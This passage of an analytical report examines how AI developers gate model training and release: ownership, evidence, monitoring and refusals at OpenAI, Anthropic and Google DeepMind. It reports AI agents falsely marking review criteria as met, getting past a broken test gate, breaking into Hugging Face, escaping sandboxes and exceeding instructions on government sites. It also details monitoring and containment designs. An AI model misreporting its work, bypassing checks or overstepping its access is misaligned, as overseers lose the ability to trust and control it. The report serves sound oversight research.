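OpenAI discloses less to the public. For major deployments, it commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying the model, plus information about safeguards if the model is above a High threshold. It may summarise or redact any of this. Under the framework, it doesn't have to publish the scores it required or name the person responsible for a safeguard. The first models launched under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini. In their system card (the safety document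 that accompanies a release), OpenAI attributed to the Safety Advisory Group as a whole the finding that neither model had reached High.

Unless a developer publishes the score it requires, readers can't tell whether a test result is a pass. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Among other results, it reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI might have required 90 per cent, or it might have wanted 95 and relied on other safeguards to make up the difference.

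Published evidence can also change after the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September and had six entries in its change log by the end of the month. OpenAI corrected scores on a health benchmark after a misconfiguration, added results from updated alignment tests, and said more about the limits of its alignment evidence. The health scores had little to do with the gate, and a public log of corrections is good practice. But outsiders judging a release decision need the evidence as it stood when the decision was made, so each evidence item should have a date and a version number.

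The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects more broadly that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves the level of assurance open. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under version 3.4 of its policy (July 2026), Anthropic covers capabilities and safeguards in a single Risk Report. For each threat, it must present evidence about what the covered models can do and how they behave, describe the safeguards in force and their effectiveness, and assess the remaining risk. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks and report noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report. This last requirement helps readers hold the company to the safeguards it has described.

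Anthropic publishes the report itself, with redactions, whereas OpenAI publishes an account drawn from its internal reports. Anthropic must disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each. The contents list of its first Risk Report, from February 2026, includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know where material is missing. GovAI welcomes the added transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

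The frameworks mostly lack acceptance criteria. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its capability tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them first. That is reasonable for tests of dangerous abilities, since new models soon make them outdated. It is a weaker reason for leaving out criteria for safeguards, because a limit on who can read the weights, or on how long an alert can go unanswered, doesn't go out of date with every new model.

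| Link | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to safeguard | Mapped internally; public information on safeguards for models above High | In the Risk Report, with redactions |
| Safeguard to evidence | In the Safeguards Report; OpenAI may publish a summary | In the Risk Report, with redactions |
| Acceptance criterion | Staff set one for each safeguard; no duty to publish it | No general duty to set one |
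| Named owner of each requirement | No duty to name one | No duty to name one; two executives approve the whole report |
| Expiry | When a significant change means a report no longer reasonably applies | No expiry date; a new report every three to six months |

Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models and practices on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Reports do not come out with each release, so if the next one follows six months later, a model released just after a coverage date may not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. A Risk Report is therefore good evidence about the company's general condition but much weaker evidence that a particular model met its requirements before launch.

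The August report shows how the delays add up. Anthropic published it on 14 August, 30 days after its coverage date of 15 July. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments that a gap of this length would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. An outside assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date, so its findings could only inform later decisions. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

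Anthropic narrows the gap by analysing some models individually. Its policy requires an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The policy also requires one within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. It doesn't require one for a release that Anthropic regards as a modest step. A document for each model, such as the Model Report under the EU's code of practice, ties evidence to a launch more directly.

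### A worked traceability table

The table below is invented. An imaginary company wants to put a new model on general release, and its gate has four requirements.

| Requirement | Owner | Evidence item | Acceptance criterion | Verifier | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. The misuse filter misses at most 1% of disallowed requests | Head of safeguards | E1. Log of 1,000 new disallowed requests, sent to the release model with the filter on | No more than 4 misses | Red team outside the safeguards department | Any change to the model or filter; otherwise 60 days |
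| R2. Only approved staff can reach the weights | Head of security | E2. List of accounts with access, and 30 days of access logs | Every account is on the approved list and uses multi-factor authentication; every log entry matches an approved task | Internal auditor, who exports the records personally | Any new copy of the weights; otherwise 30 days |
| R3. Evaluations run as the policy says | Head of evaluations | E3. Test logs with all settings and the model's fingerprint | Every test in the policy ran on the release model, at full capability and with refusals switched off | Outside tester, who reruns a sample | Any change to the fingerprint |
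| R4. Trained people staff the alert desk at all hours | Head of operations | E4. Rota for the next 60 days, and results of 20 unannounced test alerts | Two people on every shift; a human response to all 20 alerts within 15 minutes | Internal auditor, who sends the alerts | End of the rota |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. The verifier uses it to confirm that the tested model is the one the company plans to release. R1 allows 4 misses in 1,000 rather than 10 to account for chance variation in the sample.

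R3 covers only whether the tests ran properly, so the company could pass it with a very dangerous model. The test results might then mean that the gate needs more rows. The conditions in R3's acceptance criterion resemble OpenAI's, which call for the most capable settings and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.

A traceability table still needs a supporting argument. For R1, the owner should explain why the 1,000 requests resemble those of real attackers and why a 1 per cent miss rate is acceptable. If attackers can try again, a filter that stops 99 requests in 100 may only delay them, and the company would depend on the alert desk in R4 to notice the repeated attempts.

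### When the model changes after the tests

Suppose all four rows pass on Monday. On Wednesday the product team decides that the model refuses to answer too many harmless questions and trains it for another day, hoping to launch on Friday. The extra training produces new weights and a new fingerprint.

R3 lapses because its logs describe a model that the company will no longer release. R1 lapses too, even though the filter hasn't changed, because in this example the filter reads the model's answers as well as users' requests, and the retrained model may word a dangerous answer in a way the filter misses. R2 lapses because the company has a new copy of the weights, but the auditor can check the new permissions quickly. R4 stands because the same people are on duty. The company can't launch on Friday unless it reruns R1 and R3 in time.

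The table's expiry condition for R3 misses changes to the tools a model can use. If the team connects the model to a web browser without changing the weights, the fingerprint stays the same and R3 doesn't expire. Yet tests without a browser may greatly understate what the model can do with one. OpenAI's framework handles this better, because it requires a fresh assessment when a significant change in deployment, such as a major new feature or permission for users to train the model further, means that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. The invented company should add tools and forms of access to R3's expiry condition.

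OpenAI is more lenient about some small changes. If it fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below its High capability threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have risen significantly. This saves the work of retesting after every small change and will usually be harmless, but someone has to notice when there is such a reason. A company could run a short set of automated tests after every change and repeat the full set only if the scores change.

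Evidence can go out of date even when the model stays the same. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to prompt models and better tools to connect to them. A new jailbreak could suddenly invalidate R1's result. The 60-day limit in the table is a guess, but without some limit a company could keep relying on an old pass until an incident proved it wrong.

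### Why a ticked box is weak evidence

The simplest way to fill in such a table is to have each owner tick a box. Moreira's software project began with a similar system. A program outside the AI agent controlled whether work could move to the next phase, but it checked only whether the agent had marked each criterion as met. One phase required a document that compared every part of the design with a list of possible faults. The agents didn't break into the program. They marked this criterion as met throughout, although the document was almost always missing.

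Moreira then introduced two stricter kinds of criterion. For an "artifact" criterion, the program won't proceed until a particular file exists and has some content. For a "witness" criterion, a separate process must observe the event itself, such as a successful test run, and the agent has no command for recording it. In the invented table, a tick beside R4 would be a bare assertion, the rota is an artifact, and the auditor's test alerts are a witness. An artifact is better than an assertion mainly because it makes doing the work easier than faking it. It doesn't establish quality, since a rota can list people who never turn up.

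The stricter gate caused a new problem in four of the twelve trial projects. It refused to open even though the software tests had passed, because the witness process either didn't recognise the wording of the test output or never ran. All four agents got past the gate by feeding it output from real test runs and disclosed this, but invented output would have worked just as well. Moreira concludes that making a gate harder to fool while it still refuses good work leaves agents stuck and doesn't make them honest.

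In all four projects, the formal record's entry for the test criterion gave the correct result but did not mention that the witness had failed. An auditor who read only those entries would have concluded that the gate had worked in all twelve projects. The failure appeared in the agents' running account of their work, which a traceability table would normally leave out.

Moreira also found passing tests that could not have failed. One program included a safety check whose condition could never become false, and 62 passing tests did not reveal this. Mutation testing, in which someone deliberately breaks the code to see whether the tests fail, exposed the problem. The imaginary company could do the same with R1 by switching the filter off for part of the test. If the number of misses barely changed, the test would not be measuring the filter.

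This is weak evidence about AI companies because Moreira designed the method and ran the trial, the projects were small, and AI agents did the work that people would do at a release gate. Still, a manager whose launch is blocked by a broken checker has a strong reason to look for a way around it, and colleagues who see this happen often enough will stop taking refusals seriously.

Part of the remedy is to record "failed" and "not observed" as different results, which Moreira's witness process could not do. If the system that sends test alerts breaks down, R4 should be marked "not observed", and the gate should stay closed while the auditor looks for other evidence, such as telephone records from the desk. If the person in charge accepts that evidence, the exception and its reason should be recorded in the same row as the result.

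## Who owns a requirement and who decides

In the invented traceability table, the head of safeguards owns R1, the requirement that the misuse filter miss at most 1 per cent of disallowed requests. That person probably didn't build the filter and doesn't decide whether the company launches the model. Each requirement therefore involves a doer and a decider as well as an owner and a verifier. The doer carries out the work. For R1, the engineers who build and tune the filter fill this role. The decider considers all the requirements together and decides whether to open the gate.

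Some combinations of the four roles do more harm than others. An engineer who checks their own filter, however honest, will tend to try the attacks they had in mind while building it. An owner who verifies their own evidence also has a motive not to look hard, since a failed check counts against their department. An owner who also decides on the launch can waive their own requirement without anyone else learning that it was in doubt. A decider who has promised a launch date and also verifies the evidence will be tempted to read an ambiguous result as a pass. NASA guards against this by having one group judge the evidence and a different official decide. Combining doer and owner does the least harm. In a small company, the person who writes the filter can also answer for it, provided that somebody else checks it.

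The owner should also be a single post. If "the safeguards team" owns R1, each of its twenty members can assume that a colleague has tested the filter on the new product, and if nobody has, there is no one in particular to ask. Contractors' chats at Anthropic ran without bioweapon filters for eleven months. A manager who had to sign every month that the filters covered every group of users would have had a reason to check. A post works better than a named individual because a deputy or successor can take over the duties when someone goes on holiday or changes jobs. The post also needs a budget and the authority to get things fixed, because otherwise its holder would be blamed for problems they had no power to fix.

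### Anthropic: two executives approve

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) sets out how the company approves a Risk Report:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the member of staff responsible for implementing the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead.
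4. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decisions and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

Sending the comments to the directors is a good rule, because they can read the objections as well as the finished report. But they normally read them after the two executives have decided.

The procedure changes when Anthropic justifies going ahead by marginal risk, comparing its models with its competitors'. If this comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. A weaker rule applies if Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies even partly on the comparison. The report must then cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.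 The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role. If the chief executive and the RSO do, they decide whether they need anyone else's approval.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust more power over the reports. The trust can now have all or part of a Risk Report reviewed externally, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The trust can also determine that a report is heavily redacted, which is one of the two conditions for compulsory external review. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly on training, test results and safeguards. These powers mostly let the trust get information. The policy doesn't let it stop a launch except in marginal-risk cases, and the board only has to consult it before changing the policy.

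A launch can also fall between two Risk Reports. The RSO's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions, but the policy has a step-by-step procedure only for reports, not for single launches. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, which would add little burden and make the company more accountable.

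Under this policy, the RSO approves decisions, oversees implementation and resources, reviews major contracts, interprets unclear rules and receives reports of violations. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave Anthropic 75 per cent for having a dedicated risk officer, while eight of the twelve companies scored zero. However, they couldn't tell whether the RSO belonged to the "first line", which makes decisions, or the "second line", which advises and challenges the people who do. They scored an earlier version of the policy, but version 3.4 still combines the two roles, which leaves an officer who approved a launch badly placed to investigate a complaint that the launch broke the rules.

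### OpenAI: a committee advises and the chief executive decides

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group judges the evidence but doesn't make the final decision. The group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reads the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited deployment.

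The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The advisers are less independent than this arrangement suggests. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. If a member recommends an unpopular delay, the person whose launch was held up may later decide whether to reappoint that member. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

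Leadership can even decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule applies to ordinary launches as well as urgent risks. It is sensible to prevent a deadlocked committee from blocking an urgent repair, but the framework already has a fast track for urgent risks.

### Google DeepMind: a forum with unpublished rules

Google discloses much less. Version 3.1 of its framework (April 2026) refers to the body that must accept the remaining risk only as "the appropriate governance function". The same function can allow a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities. The framework's governance section states that Google has clearly allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures, but names no council or post.

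Two bodies appear in Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026). Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Futures Council is made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. As Google describes it, the council advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks and has no part in approving particular launches.

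The Launch Review forum is probably the "appropriate governance function", or part of it, but Google doesn't say so, and the report came out two months before version 3.1. Neither document discloses who sits on the forum or whether one member's objection can stop a release. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also finds no account of who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Other companies are more specific. Stelling and colleagues quote the framework of the Emirati company G42, which lists the four posts on its governance board, including the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel.

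### Who can refuse, and who finds out

| Question | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google (version 3.1 and the February report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse? | The chief executive and the RSO; also the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive or a designee; the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend against | The "appropriate governance function", probably the Launch Review forum |
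| Who can overrule a refusal? | No rule | The chief executive can overrule the advisers, and the board can reverse the chief executive | Not disclosed |
| Who learns of it? | The board and the trust receive decisions and internal comments after a report is approved | OpenAI records the advisers' decision and reasoning; the board committee can ask for reports, and employees for a summary | Not disclosed |
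| Who owns each requirement? | Nobody named; the RSO is responsible for the whole policy | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The rules on refusals are the least developed. Anthropic's duty to inform the board and the trust begins when the two executives approve a report. The policy doesn't require them to mention earlier drafts they sent back, although the internal comments might reveal what happened. OpenAI's board committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for anything it wants, but it has to know there is something to ask about. Directors would learn a good deal from a list of refusals and what changed after each one, because a gate that never refuses anything may have little effect.

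### Owners of single requirements

All three companies explain more about who makes the overall decision than about who is responsible for each requirement, and most of the industry does the same. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies at least 50 per cent for their go/no-go procedures, but nine scored 25 per cent or less on whether their frameworks identify the owners of risks. Microsoft scored highest on risk ownership, with 75 per cent, because it delegates the management of risks to designated senior executives.

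Even that is less precise than a traceability table, since an executive can own "cyber risk" while no specific person is responsible for the filter on one product. The scores are also limited as evidence because they involve judgment and measure what companies promise in public. Anthropic and Google have both since replaced the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues scored.

OpenAI has posts whose holders could own requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules, mentions a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness and a Chief Information Security Officer, but only as people who may propose changes to the document. Responsibility for complying with the rules goes to legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. Naming these companies helps a regulator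 who needs to know which one to pursue, but not an engineer who finds a broken filter and needs to know whom to call.

These companies may well keep fuller lists internally. They also have a fair reason not to publish people's names, which would show anyone trying to steal a model whom to target. Publishing job titles carries less of that risk. Unless companies publish at least the job title responsible for each requirement, outsiders can't tell whether every requirement has an owner or whether two departments have each left some to the other.

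### Staff reports as a check on owners

An owner's colleagues may know about something missing from the evidence that the owner submits to the verifier. In the invented company, the head of security could submit an accurate list of accounts with access to the model's weights. An engineer might know that a second copy of the weights is on a test server that the list doesn't cover. The company will hear about the copy only if the engineer can safely report it to someone other than the head of security.

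Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report possible violations of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, recording its findings and protecting the reporter from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

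Anthropic also promises that non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising an employer, will not prevent current or former staff from raising safety concerns. In March 2026 it announced an informal way for employees to ask first if they aren't sure whether something is a violation.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can raise concerns about violations or about how the company implements the framework, and OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating them. The framework refers staff to a separate policy on raising concerns and doesn't itself promise protection from retaliation, which is why Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25 per cent on this point and Anthropic 90 per cent. They gave xAI 75 per cent, partly because its framework protects staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. The governance section of Google's framework doesn't mention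 a reporting channel for staff.

Staff can report only what they can see. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 of these employees and to give the others a minimally redacted version. The company says some of the material is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing organisation. This reason is plausible, and 200 employees is still a large number of potential critics, but they may not include the engineer who knows about the test server.

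Reporting channels also work best for clear breaches. An engineer can report that a required log is missing because that is a matter of fact. It is much harder to report that a safety argument is too weak when the policy lets the people who approved the argument judge its strength. At Anthropic, the RSO also makes the judgment calls on what the policy means, so the executive investigating a complaint may have to rely on the RSO's interpretation.

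### When the adviser recommends delay and the chief executive disagrees

Suppose a week before a launch, testers find a jailbreak that gets dangerous biological advice past the filter one time in ten. The senior safety adviser recommends waiting three weeks while engineers repair the filter, which is reasonable. Launching on schedule is also reasonable, because the chief executive believes the monitoring team will catch anyone who uses the jailbreak, and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

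At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for assessing whether the safeguards are sufficient and advising the chief executive, who can overrule that advice, accept the remaining risk and launch on time. An employee who reported the launch as a violation might well be told that everyone had followed the procedure. The board could reverse the decision, but the framework doesn't require the launch to wait for the board, or anyone to tell the directors about the disagreement first. A reversal a week later would still do some good if OpenAI hosts the model, but would be too late if it has published the weights.

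At Anthropic, the outcome depends partly on who the adviser is. Suppose the decision depends on a Risk Report. The chief executive and the RSO approve the report together, so if the RSO wants to wait, the launch should wait. However, the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them and doesn't specify who appoints or can remove the RSO. If the chief executive can remove the RSO, the RSO's refusal is a much weaker check. If the adviser is one of the specialists who drafted the report, the two executives can approve it over the objection, and the board and the trust may read about it afterwards.

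Who has to approve also depends on the chief executive's main argument. The board and the trust must approve if the argument is that the competitor's model makes the extra risk small, but not if it is that monitoring is good enough. The filter is equally weak in both cases, so a chief executive in a hurry has a reason to base the report on monitoring.

An outsider can't tell how Google would handle the case. The Launch Review forum would presumably have to approve the release, but its published description doesn't cover how the forum treats a dissenting member or who hears an appeal.

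One fairly modest rule would improve matters at all three companies. The chief executive could still overrule the adviser, but only in writing and with reasons, and the board would receive both sides' arguments a few days before the launch. An absolute veto is harder to defend, because an adviser who is blamed for accidents but not for lost income has a reason to refuse too often, and a chief executive who feared that would look for an agreeable adviser. The competitor might launch first during the short wait, but the directors would have a chance to stop the release before anyone could use the jailbreak.

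## Gates before training and internal use

A gate at public release protects outsiders from a finished model, but by then the developer has been running the model for months in training, in tests and as an assistant to its own staff. If someone steals the weights during those months, or the model damages another organisation's systems in a test, blocking the release won't undo the harm.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text and takes no actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Many of these tasks involve tools, so the model may run code or contact other computers while its developers are still shaping its behaviour. Testing carries a similar risk. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to let it try, usually without the safeguards that will later protect the public. Developers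 therefore need a gate before the tests that supply evidence for the release gate.

Internal use gives the model access to the company's own code and systems, yet frameworks, including Meta's and Google's, mostly treat it less strictly than a launch. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 applies the company's risk process to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", when the risk is that a model evades human oversight.

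### The gap in OpenAI's monitoring

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every training run or other use of its models that involved tools.

OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered riskiest because they combined capable models with access to tools, networks and sensitive systems. These priorities were reasonable, but they left some evaluations unmonitored. As with Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats, a traceability table would have exposed the gap only if it had separate rows for training, evaluation and staff use.

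*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees had warned top executives about security months earlier. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The launch date was putting pressure on tests that were supposed to inform the launch. If OpenAI had required a signed finding that the test environment was secure, the two employees could have taken their objection to whoever had to sign it.

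Anthropic and Meta also each reported that models had escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running untrusted software) during internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

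### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of executing code. It then reviewed its workloads (computing jobs, such as a training run or a set of tests) one by one to decide which could safely resume.

On 7 August the company also concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.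 According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

Before a workload could resume, it had to meet new security requirements, which OpenAI was still introducing:

1. Any job that runs code written by a model, or other untrusted code, needs a stronger sandbox.
2. A break-in at one job or supporting service must not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks.
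3. Engineers remove shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing access rights, and test the boundaries with simulated attacks.

OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra and to all cyber-related work. By 18 August, some Astra training and tests met the requirements, but many workloads were still on hold. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. That order seems right, because researchers needed that work to judge whether the rest could restart.

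The rule about break-ins specifies a result, which a red team can check by taking over one service and seeing how far it gets. The requirement for a "stronger" sandbox is harder to check because OpenAI did not publish how strong it must be.

The new monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI requires this for all RL training and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement extends to every use with tools. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the monitored inference (running the model to produce output).

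Despite that serious expense, the response can still be slow compared with how fast software works. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both periods run out, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detects the activity.

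It is also unclear how the August measures relate to the halt in development that the Preparedness Framework requires at the Critical level. Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk. OpenAI itself said that Astra "may" have reached the threshold, and it continued some Astra training. OpenAI did not present the new requirements as the missing Critical standard, though they might be a first version of it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) presents the measures as part of a broader tightening. The announcement does not show whether the halt had applied and ended or had never formally begun.

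### The September guidelines for training

OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites, in one case reposting public information elsewhere online. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

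Three days later OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out guidelines for a gate before training. Its main recommendation is that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier RL run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the recommendations apply to starting a run as well as continuing one.

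The safety case should cover three layers of protection:

- **Alignment training.** Staff review the training data by hand and with automated tools, and they adjust the graders that award rewards. AI agents look for faulty tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit.
- **Containment.** Engineers secure both the sandbox and the research systems that host it, while red teams keep looking for ways out. The company stores records of what agents do in RL training, evaluations and internal use, in a form that nobody can alter.
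- **Monitoring.** The monitors should miss very little misbehaviour of the known kinds, and staff have a deadline for responding to priority alerts.

The unalterable records are important because a monitor built for known kinds of misbehaviour may miss a new kind. Investigators can search the records later for something nobody thought to look for at the time.

Once the safety case is complete, another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. This is a stronger check than inviting comments, because somebody has the job of disagreeing. However, a dissenter who reports to the leader of the training run and hopes to work on the next one may raise only minor flaws.

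The case then goes to the head or vice-president of a research department, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The veto would give the head of safety a power over training that the Safety Advisory Group lacks over release. The veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could overturn it or easily replace the person who used it.

Under the guidelines, the senior leaders in charge of a run should also own its safety case and answer for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese account, gives heads of research and research vice-presidents as examples. Those posts are also among the reviewers, so the same person could own a safety case and vote on it, although the head of safety and the chief scientist could still refuse.

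Performance reviews are a good way to get a busy manager's attention, but a manager who loses a bonus whenever an incident becomes known has a reason to keep incidents quiet. Rewarding thorough safety cases and prompt, candid responses to incidents would be safer.

Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, should be able to see the safety documents. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the contents are true, for example by comparing a claim about the sandbox with the sandbox itself.

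Under the guidelines, if nobody acknowledges a priority alert before the deadline, the affected run should stop automatically. The company should also have a plan for immediately pausing every run whose safety case may have become invalid, for instance because someone has found a new vulnerability. Such a plan deals with expired evidence better than a fixed date does. The automatic stop is easier to defeat, since a tired engineer can acknowledge an alert without investigating it.

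After a serious case of misalignment, researchers should run experiments to find the cause. They might remove one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or run the model repeatedly from the same point to see how often it recurs. They should also be able to trace where the company has used the misaligned model's output, because if the model wrote training data for other models or graded their work, retiring it would not remove its influence. Staff should get regular updates and be able to request the raw records. OpenAI should warn affected third parties as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

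The sources differ on how far these guidelines were in force. 卜 presents them as a safety red line that OpenAI has formally drawn. OpenAI is more tentative. It writes that the documents "should be required", calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practices. Both Chinese accounts report that the company had begun putting the recommendations into practice.

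| Part of the gate | Announced as current practice on 18 August | Recommended on 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Step it blocks | Restarting a workload that doesn't meet the new security requirements | Starting or continuing any frontier RL run |
| Evidence | Security requirements for each workload; stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training | A safety case on alignment training, containment and monitoring |
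| Owner | No post named | The senior leaders in charge of the run |
| Challenge to the evidence | Simulated attacks on the research environment | A dissenting report, and access for auditors |
| Who can refuse | No post named | Each of several senior leaders |
| Pause during a run | Staff pause if they can't rule out a likely critical breach within 30 minutes | Automatic if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time |

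On 23 October, four weeks after the second pause began, OpenAI announced that it had resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* report that the company first tightened security and barred internet access during training. If OpenAI followed its guidelines, it has a safety case and a dissenting report for each run it restarted. Publishing even one redacted pair would show how well the new gate works.

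### Three stages from research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards in three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. For external deployment, it protects against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the first stage. Training takes place in environments with no internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI has also set up a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

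The automatic stop is more important than the fast switch because it removes the half-hour in which people decide whether an alert is genuine. The switch's 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so it saves very little time if staff first spend 29 minutes arguing about an ambiguous alert.

The stages are natural places for gates, but a list of safeguards for each stage doesn't establish when a model may move to the next. OpenAI would also need to specify what results the sandbox tests must produce before its own staff can use the model, and who can refuse permission. The move from research to internal use needs particular care because the model leaves an environment built to contain it and starts working with the company's code and staff.

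### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic paused at an earlier stage, before pretraining its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the protection of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research continued.

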